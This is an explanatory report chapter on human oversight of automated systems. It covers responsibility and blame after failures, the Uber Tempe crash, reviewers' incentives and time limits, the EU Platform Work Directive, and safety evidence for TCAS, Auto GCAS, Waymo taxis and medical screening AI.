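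Colonoscopy is harder, since the doctor can't easily go back once the examination is over. If the software normally raises the adenoma detection rate by 9 to 14 percentage points, a clinic that switched it off for one examination in ten would miss adenomas in about one more patient per 100 examined. Using recorded videos instead would avoid those misses, but watching a video doesn't exercise the skill of steering the camera.

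Whichever method it chooses, an organisation has to measure unaided performance to know whether the practice is working. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and as many again afterwards. One doctor would take a long time to do that many, so the clinic would have to pool results across the department. Where the right answers are known, as with a set of old scans, each reader can take a much shorter test. A reader whose unaided results are getting worse needs more practice, and somebody else should check the software until her results recover.

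## Who is responsible, and what authority and time they need

When an AI system harms somebody, people ask who was responsible. They may be asking who had to act (duty), who has to explain what happened (accountability), who deserves criticism (blame), or who has to pay or face punishment (legal liability).

Suppose an update makes a hospital's head scan software miss small bleeds. The provider's engineers find the fault but take three weeks to tell anyone. Meanwhile, a radiologist with a long queue glances at an unflagged scan and signs the report, and the patient suffers brain damage.

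| | Who | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to act | The radiologist (overseer) | Her job was to read the scan before signing |
| Accountability | The hospital (deployer) | It chose the software, set the workload and holds the records |
| Blame | Mostly the provider | Its engineers knew about the fault and kept quiet |
| Legal liability | Probably the hospital, perhaps the provider too | Employers generally pay for their staff's negligence, and the product was defective |

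The answers depend on the details of the story. If the provider had warned the hospital on the first day and a manager had forgotten to pass the message on, the hospital would bear most of the blame. If the radiologist had plenty of time and never opened the images, she would deserve much of the blame, though the hospital would probably still pay. The law can also change the answers. Under new EU rules for products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless.

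A deployer can also be liable when no overseer was involved. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

### When nobody seems responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that the maker or user of a machine is normally responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. But a system that learns from data may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. If responsibility requires control, neither is responsible for that behaviour, and it makes little sense to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

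However, people can foresee that a system will fail without foreseeing how. A hospital that buys software with a 90% detection rate knows that the software will miss about one bleed in ten, but not which patients' bleeds it will miss. The hospital accepts those misses when it switches the software on. This leaves a responsibility gap only for failures that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. In 2021, Daniel Tigard went further and denied that there is any gap, arguing that people hold each other responsible in more flexible ways than Matthias assumed.

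Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in the same year that there are several gaps that need different remedies. This seems more useful to a deployer. An insurance scheme can compensate a patient when nobody was at fault, but it doesn't give anyone the job of explaining to her why the software failed or of preventing the next failure. A hospital can close those two gaps by naming people to do both jobs before it starts using the software.

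John Danaher has suggested that some gaps in responsibility are welcome, because letting a machine make a tragic choice can spare people the burden of making it. That may be true of real dilemmas, but most of the mistakes overseers deal with, such as confusing two people with the same name, don't involve a dilemma.

### When the wrong person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

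One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They became confused and did not recognise that the plane had stalled. The EDPS, which draws on Elish, warns that the label "pilot error" often hides inadequate training, badly designed displays and pressure from the employer.

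Ordinary people seem to assign blame in a similar way. In experiments that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2020, participants read about cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. The operator in such a case may still be at fault, because a company can deserve a great deal of blame without the operator deserving any less.

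### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash almost second by second. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail to work out what each party could have done.

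Vasquez had time to stop. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and investigators found that Vasquez would have had a clear view of her from then on. At 44 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 100 feet before braking. Based on the police estimate of the car's braking power, it would then have needed about 70 more feet to stop, for a total of about half the available distance. But Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about one second before it, when it was too late to stop. She had looked down 23 times in the previous three minutes.

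Uber had removed several safeguards that might have saved Herzberg anyway. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo thought their systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

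Uber's software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement and so failed to predict where she was going. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but, as designed, did not brake for the next second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on Vasquez to act during that second, but the software gave her no alert until it was over.

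Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera recorded the driver, but Uber rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. It stresses that it does not assign fault or blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

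*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly when such a car endangers someone. It isn't, but an attentive driver would not have needed to respond instantly. The job Uber gave her was also hard because she had to stay alert, night after night, on a route she had already completed 73 times in self-driving mode, while the car nearly always drove without needing her help. The NTSB calls long distraction a typical effect of this kind of work.

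Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death and broke a rule she knew. But Uber could foresee that some of its 254 operators in Tempe would stop paying attention, and it had cheap ways to prevent or catch this. After the crash it put a second person back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention live and left Volvo's emergency braking on, all of which it could have done before. Punishing only Vasquez is therefore hard to defend as a judgment about who deserved blame, even if prosecutors had no good way to hold the company criminally liable.

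### Before anyone blames the overseer

It is fair to hold an overseer responsible for a mistake only if she could reasonably have prevented it. That requires the power to stop or change the decision, freedom to use that power without suffering for it, access to the relevant information, and enough time. (These largely follow from the four conditions for effective oversight, turned into things that an employer has to provide.)

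Overseers need authority over the decisions they are held responsible for. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40% received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. It would therefore have been unreasonable to blame the group's members for the grades.

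Penalties for overriding an algorithm can be subtle. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from people on welfare, staff had to review debt notices but had targets that rewarded them for the number they sent out.

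The earlier rule for when to override, applied to a reviewer's own costs instead of the public's, shows how strongly such pressure can affect her. Let *q* be the probability, in her own estimation, that an output is wrong. If a wrong override costs her *w* in trouble and a missed error costs her *m*, then overriding is better for her only if

*q* > *w* / (*w* + *m*)

Suppose a missed error harms the public four times as much as a wrong override. An overseer should then override whenever she thinks an output is more than 20% likely to be wrong. But if her manager questions every override and almost nobody looks at what she approves, a wrong override might cause her four times as much trouble as a missed error. She would then wait until she is 80% sure the output is wrong. Even if she is honest and competent, she may let through most of the errors she suspects.

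An employer can remove much of this pressure by making the two choices equally easy, with the same number of clicks and the same chance of being checked. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises deployers to record overrides and look for patterns. These records can protect a reviewer by showing what she saw and did, but a manager can also use them to single out whoever overrides most. An organisation should therefore decide in advance how it will use them.

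Uber's one-second delay is a clear example of how not to inform an overseer. The software had detected an emergency but did not alert the only person who could deal with it, so she had to notice it herself.

### Seventy-two seconds

Time is the easiest of these to check. If a benefits office expects a reviewer to get through 400 cases in an eight-hour day, she has

8 × 3,600 / 400 = 72 seconds

for each. This already flatters the office, since it assumes that she never takes a break. With an hour for lunch, messages and a meeting, she has 63 seconds.

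Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on the question. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows somebody driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. In 72 seconds, a reviewer might check that two dates of birth match, but she could not read a file with several letters in it, let alone telephone the claimant.

Correcting errors also reduces the average time she has for each remaining case, so the more she corrects, the less carefully she can look for others. Suppose that 20 of the 400 outputs are wrong, and that overriding one takes ten minutes because she has to find the evidence and write down a reason. If she overrides all 20, she spends 200 minutes on them and has 280 minutes left for the other 380 cases, or 44 seconds each. If she overrides nothing, she has the full 72 seconds for each case and can probably finish on time.

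If a proper review takes five minutes, 400 cases a day take just over 33 hours, which is more than four reviewers can do. An office that can't afford that many reviewers can give its one reviewer fewer cases. If 60 of the 400 would end or cut somebody's benefit, she can review those in five hours and use the rest of the day for overrides and a small sample of the others. If the office keeps one reviewer on all 400 cases, it can't honestly tell claimants that a person considered each decision.

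To find out how long a review takes, the office could time a few good reviewers, with no quota, on cases that contain deliberately planted errors. If they catch 80% of the errors at five minutes a case and hardly more at eight, five minutes is a sensible allowance. The office also needs a rule that on busy days, unreviewed cases should wait or go to somebody else, so that no decision takes effect without review because the reviewer ran out of time.

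### Does accountability make people careful?

The evidence only partly supports the common argument that holding overseers accountable, even somewhat unfairly, is justified because it makes them pay attention.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of these problems and followed fewer of the wrong recommendations. Holding students accountable for other parts of the task, such as how quickly they responded, did not have this benefit. An office that holds its reviewers accountable for cases closed per day should therefore not expect them to become more accurate.

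In an earlier experiment by the same group, telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no detectable difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. There were only about two dozen pilots, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Professionals may also feel so accountable already that telling them adds little, which would explain why telling students worked. And careful pilots may be the kind of people who feel accountable, in which case an employer can't produce the same result by telling staff to feel that way.

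Other research suggests why the kind of accountability matters. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and concluded that people think more carefully when they know, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know and who cares how they reached the decision. If they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to agree with it. If they have already decided, they mostly look for justifications.

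When a reviewer knows that her manager is proud of the new software and wants her to agree with it, accountability may make her more deferential. This seems to have happened with the bail judges, who were more likely to follow advice to detain just before an election. In a study that the EDPS describes, researchers from the European Commission tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

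It would be better to pick a few of a reviewer's cases at random each week, including both approvals and overrides, and have an experienced colleague who has not seen the system's answers ask how she checked them. She would know in advance that this would happen, but not which cases would be picked. No experiment seems to have tested exactly this in AI oversight, so an organisation that tries it should also measure whether she catches a larger share of the system's errors.

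### Checking the people who check

Overseers can be careless, biased or too close to the companies they watch, so somebody has to oversee them too. Johann Laux, who later devised the gate-and-switch test with Baum, has proposed doing this through "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from political theory. Democracies hold elections and keep independent courts because people with power may abuse it, and citizens can trust a government more when those safeguards exist. Laux derives six principles for overseers, which he intends mainly for public bodies:

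| Principle | What it could mean in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Justification | The office has to show evidence that its reviewers catch errors |
| Periodical mandates | It changes its outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide the most serious cases |
| Limited powers | No single body sets the rules, audits them and hears complaints |
| Accountability before the law | Claimants can appeal, and can sue over negligent oversight |
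| Transparency | The office publishes how review works and how well reviewers do in tests |

The principles can conflict. A new auditor is less likely to protect a client for the sake of its fees, but also knows less about how the client's software fails. Collective decisions help only if the group is large enough and its members judge independently. Laux notes that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification may guard against one person's bad motives, but that a third person would be needed to improve competence much. Two people who disagree have no majority. If three people are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

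The EDPS puts more emphasis on how employers treat overseers than on what overseers might do wrong. It recommends stable contracts, healthy hours, enough time, practice on real failures of the system, and a culture in which nobody fears the consequences of overriding it. When something goes wrong, it wants the organisation to investigate the whole arrangement instead of looking for a scapegoat. If an operator missed an alert, for instance, investigators should ask how many other alerts she was dealing with.

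American law bars anyone from using National Transportation Safety Board reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps explaining an accident separate from deciding who pays for it. A hospital could similarly separate its investigations of missed bleeds from its disciplinary procedure, as long as someone still deals with the rare overseer who was drunk or malicious.

This kind of advice depends on the goodwill of managers, and in Poland and Australia managers contributed to the problem. Laux's principles would expose such managers to outside scrutiny, but a reviewer who cannot risk losing her job still needs a legal right to protect her.

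### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is due to protect one group of overseers from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing their work. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as delivery and taxi services. These companies must employ enough people to oversee the automated systems that manage their workers, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, but has no comparable protection against being fired for using that authority.

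The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. This seems needed. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, described by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. At least every two years, companies must also evaluate how automated decisions affect their workers, and involve the workers' representatives. This gives outsiders a chance to notice if the overseers approve everything.

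The directive does not say how long a human must spend on a decision, so the requirement for "enough people" will have to serve in place of a time limit. It is also unclear how a court would treat a company that says it disciplined an overseer for careless overrides rather than for overriding at all. Records of how the overseer checked her cases would help either side prove its case.

Most of these overseers can't yet rely on the protection, because an overseer generally can't use the directive against a private employer until their country passes its own law. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to do so, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the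 day before the deadline, found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, but this takes years. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers.

Even once every country has complied, the protection will apply only at platform companies, so it won't cover the radiologist or the benefits reviewer. Their employers can protect them without waiting for a law. For example, a hospital can promise in a radiologist's contract not to punish her for overriding the AI in good faith, and let her take a dispute about this to someone outside her department.

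## Transport and medical systems that act without a human

Some systems in aircraft, cars and clinics act when nobody can override them in time. The reasons for removing the human vary. A pilot may be unconscious, for example, or a patient may have no specialist to see. The reason determines what the machine must outperform, and so how much evidence is needed to justify using it.

### Collision warnings that overrule the controller

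Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two equipped aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots usually have less than a minute to avoid a collision.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching the same point over Überlingen, in southern Germany, at the same height. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both and was working at two screens, while maintenance work had disabled his main phone lines and part of his warning system. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, but the crew followed the controller's instruction. The Boeing's crew also descended, following a command from their own TCAS.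 The aircraft collided and all 71 people on board died, many of them children.

The rules at the time did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization then required pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

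This rule makes sense even if TCAS's instructions are no better than a controller's. The controller couldn't see what TCAS had told either crew, and an instruction that is safe if both crews follow it can be fatal if only one does. Binding both crews to the same source is therefore safer than letting each choose whichever advice seems better.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, seldom has to intervene. When it does, pilots normally fly the avoidance manoeuvre themselves, although some newer Airbus jets can fly it automatically. Near-collisions are too rare to provide much test data, so engineers rely heavily on simulated encounters.

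### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes black out because a tight turn drains blood from the brain, or are too busy to notice how close the ground is. According to Weber (2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*), flying into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares a jet's path with a map of the terrain. When it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, according to Aerospace Testing International, it takes control, steers the jet to safety and hands control back. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog, but it doesn't need the pilot to act.

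The system pulled the aircraft up 1,670 times without a failure in 103 test flights before the US Air Force put it into service, according to Air Combat Command, which runs most Air Force fighters. One researcher calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

The system has since saved people who would almost certainly have died. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who blacked out in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the jet up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

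### What a clean record proves

A system that has never failed may still have a failure rate above zero. Suppose it fails in a share *r* of cases, and that failures are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For large *n*, the bound is about

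3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A record of 3,000 clean cases therefore bounds the failure rate at 0.1%, and the 1,670 clean pull-ups bound it at 0.18%. (The earlier rule for how many decisions an auditor has to sample is the same calculation in reverse.) Failures raise the bound. With one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, with two it becomes 6.3, and with three it becomes 7.8.

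Whether 0.18% is low enough depends on the alternative. An unconscious pilot heading for the ground will almost certainly die, so a system that failed one time in ten would still be well worth having. Avoiding pull-ups when nothing is wrong is a more demanding requirement, since a sudden climb could hit another jet in the formation. The pull-ups provide little evidence of how well the system meets it, because the relevant number is how many flights the system completed without interfering. Even if none of the 103 test flights had included a needless pull-up, the true rate could still have been as high as 3% of flights.

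The rule also applies only to cases like those tested. If testers flew mostly over mountains, 1,670 successes would not bound the failure rate over the sea.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A driverless car replaces a conscious driver who usually gets home without a crash, so it needs far more evidence of safety than Auto GCAS does.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison by the company covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Two more recent sources have not been through peer review. Waymo publishes its own figures, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS),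 a research body that insurers fund. It covers about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The table gives crashes per million miles:

| Type of crash | Source | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to the police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Any injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
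| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Such a comparison is hard to make fair because American rules long required companies to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, while people don't report about half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues began with 977 incidents from several companies. They removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736. They then read each description and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the incidents to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, which over 50 million miles gives the rate of 1.28 per million. For human drivers, they used police records from the same urban areas and left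 out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

The choice of human benchmark can greatly affect how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis spend their time. Teoh and colleagues do neither and cover a wider area. Both still find a large advantage for Waymo's cars there, of 90% and about 76% respectively, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on which benchmark is better.

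Waymo's rate of all police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, though Waymo had just two such crashes there.

The injury figures also look better because nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't explain the whole difference, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. The comparison also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows that the cars do better than the average driver, which is what matters when a taxi replaces one, but not that they do better than a careful driver.

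### What remote staff do

Remote workers still help these cars. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can request more information from one of them. The car keeps driving itself, and Waymo says this help is part of the reason it could expand safely.

This job is very different from the one Uber gave Rafaela Vasquez, who had to notice danger herself and take over within seconds. A remote worker responds after the car has flagged a situation as difficult, and the car can usually slow down or stop while it waits. This arrangement offers no protection when the car makes a mistake without detecting any difficulty. A remote worker also couldn't realistically save someone who steps into the road a second before impact.

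Outsiders can't easily tell how much the remote staff contribute, because the federal crash database uses the same label for a person who answers a car's questions and one who steers it remotely. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to separate the two and to require companies to publish their mileage. Only Waymo published its mileage in usable detail.

### Have the cars driven enough to judge deaths?

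In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same statistics to deaths on the road. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. They pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% better would take about 11 billion miles.

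In June 2026, Waymo's 271.3 million miles were just short of the first target. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they must have passed it soon afterwards. But the target applies only to miles without a death. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. A driver in the Waymo could not have prevented the death, but the statistics for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count it.

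Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths. Its figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. At most three of the crashes it counted were therefore fatal, though it leaves out cases for which it could not get the police report in time. The rule gives these bounds:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
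|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The national figure of 1.09 is probably the wrong comparison for these. It includes motorways, and it counts deaths per mile driven by everyone, so a fatal collision between two cars counts once against the mileage of both. The IIHS data are a closer match. On ordinary roads in Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show parity. One fatal crash in Waymo's 271.3 million miles would still show parity, but two would narrowly fail to.

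Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to reach a conclusion about deaths. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Even the upper bound on the rate, based on three crashes, is only about a seventh of the human rate. It would be surprising if cars that prevented so many serious injuries caused more deaths than human drivers, but it is possible if they had a rare fault that was usually fatal.

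### Failures that an average can hide

A fleet of driverless cars can crash less often than human drivers and still fail in ways that people rarely do. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have got out to look, but crash statistics count this the same as any other serious injury.

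Some failures don't appear in crash rates. American drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the American road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that stopped for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo reported no collisions and updated the software in its whole fleet by 17 November 2025.

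A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This suggests that the problem continued, but it doesn't prove that the update was useless, because Waymo's cars also drove many more miles in that period.

Critics are therefore right that a good average can hide a new kind of failure. Suppose a car completes 3,000 trips without a serious mistake and comes across a stopped school bus on 30 of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate is at most 0.1% for all trips but could be as high as 10% for trips with a stopped bus. The rule also assumes that failures are independent. One careless driver who illegally passes a school bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do it, but a flaw in shared software can appear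 in thousands of cars on the same day.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) goes beyond averages by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company. But the crash types come from police reports about human drivers, and none of them covers dragging somebody while pulling over.

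The new failures don't cancel out the benefit. If human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes where the driverless cars had three, those three already include any new kinds of crash that caused serious injuries. Putting a driver back in every car would recreate Vasquez's job, with even less for the driver to do. It makes more sense to test rare, dangerous situations deliberately and to investigate mistakes that hurt nobody. Someone also needs the authority to restrict the whole fleet, such as by keeping cars away from school bus routes until tests show that a fix works.

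Software updates also complicate the evidence, because Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions. A company can't drive another 275 million miles before every release, so it has to rely on simulations and test tracks to show that a new version is at least as safe as the old one. The road record therefore mostly shows how well the company judges the safety of new versions.

### Eye screening without a specialist

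Diabetes can damage the retina, and untreated damage can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first AI system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the result is either a referral to an eye doctor or a repeat test in a year.

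The FDA relied on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The company had to set its targets in advance, and independent experts judged the results using more detailed images than the software had. Among the patients with usable results, the software detected 173 of 198 with more than mild disease (87.4%) and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others.

It therefore missed about one patient in eight, which would be an alarming failure rate for a system like Auto GCAS. But the FDA noted that about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. If 100 patients have the disease and only 50 see a specialist, the specialist can find at most 50 cases. The software will find more than that if it tests at least 58 of the 100. The disease also usually develops slowly, so the next year's test gives another chance to catch a missed case, unless the software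 repeats the mistake.

This argument supports using the software for people who would otherwise go without screening. A patient who already sees a specialist every year could be worse off if she switched to the software. Her clinic should also tell her that the test covers only diabetic eye disease, since an eye doctor might also notice glaucoma.

Staff still take the photographs and retake any that the software can't read, and an eye doctor examines every patient it refers. Nobody routinely checks the negative results, so a clinic would need to follow up a sample of those patients to find out how many cases the software misses.

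### Scans that only software reads

Radiologists and AI already work together in many hospitals, but experiments have shown that physicians often ignore AI's good advice and accept its bad advice. Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, therefore argue in a 2025 editorial that hospitals should give radiologists and AI separate work. They propose three arrangements. The AI could gather information from the patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan, or the radiologist could read it first and leave the AI to write the report. In the most radical arrangement, the AI would handle some scans alone, radiologists would handle others, and the two would share the rest, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

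Separating the work keeps the AI's answer from influencing the radiologist. But somebody still has to judge which scans are simple enough for the AI. If the AI decides, it can confidently misread a scan and keep it rather than pass it to a radiologist. Rajpurkar doesn't think AI is ready to take over routine work in general. "We're not there yet," he said in a Radiological Society of North America press release, adding that the turning point would come when a system could do what a senior trainee does.

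Some of the best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the same mammograms. The AI alone would have led to 246 cancers being found, and the two radiologists together to 250, a difference small enough for the AI to count as no worse by the study's standard. But radiologists discussed every suspicious mammogram before recalling a woman for more tests, so even the result for the AI alone depended on people to rule out its false alarms.

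MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, tested a more cautious use of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but the AI system sent those that looked low-risk to only one. In final results published in January 2026, cancers were found between screenings in 1.55 women per 1,000 with the AI and 1.76 without it. That rate is especially useful because it includes cancers that screening missed. The trial is good evidence for replacing one of the two readers, but it can't show what would happen if both were replaced, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

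In 2022 Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A person still reads any X-ray that the software can't classify as normal with confidence.

The Stockholm figures suggest that the hospital should wait before letting software clear head scans alone. The best software missed 17 bleeds and a single human reader missed 24, so the software would be an improvement in a hospital where only one junior doctor reads each scan. But in Stockholm two people read every scan, and together they missed only about 8, so letting the software clear scans alone there would roughly double the number of missed bleeds.

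### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that it would let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents it as the first such programme that an American state has approved. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and the reasons for trying it include a shortage of doctors and the cost of appointments. Doctors check the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and the system passes certain cases to a person.

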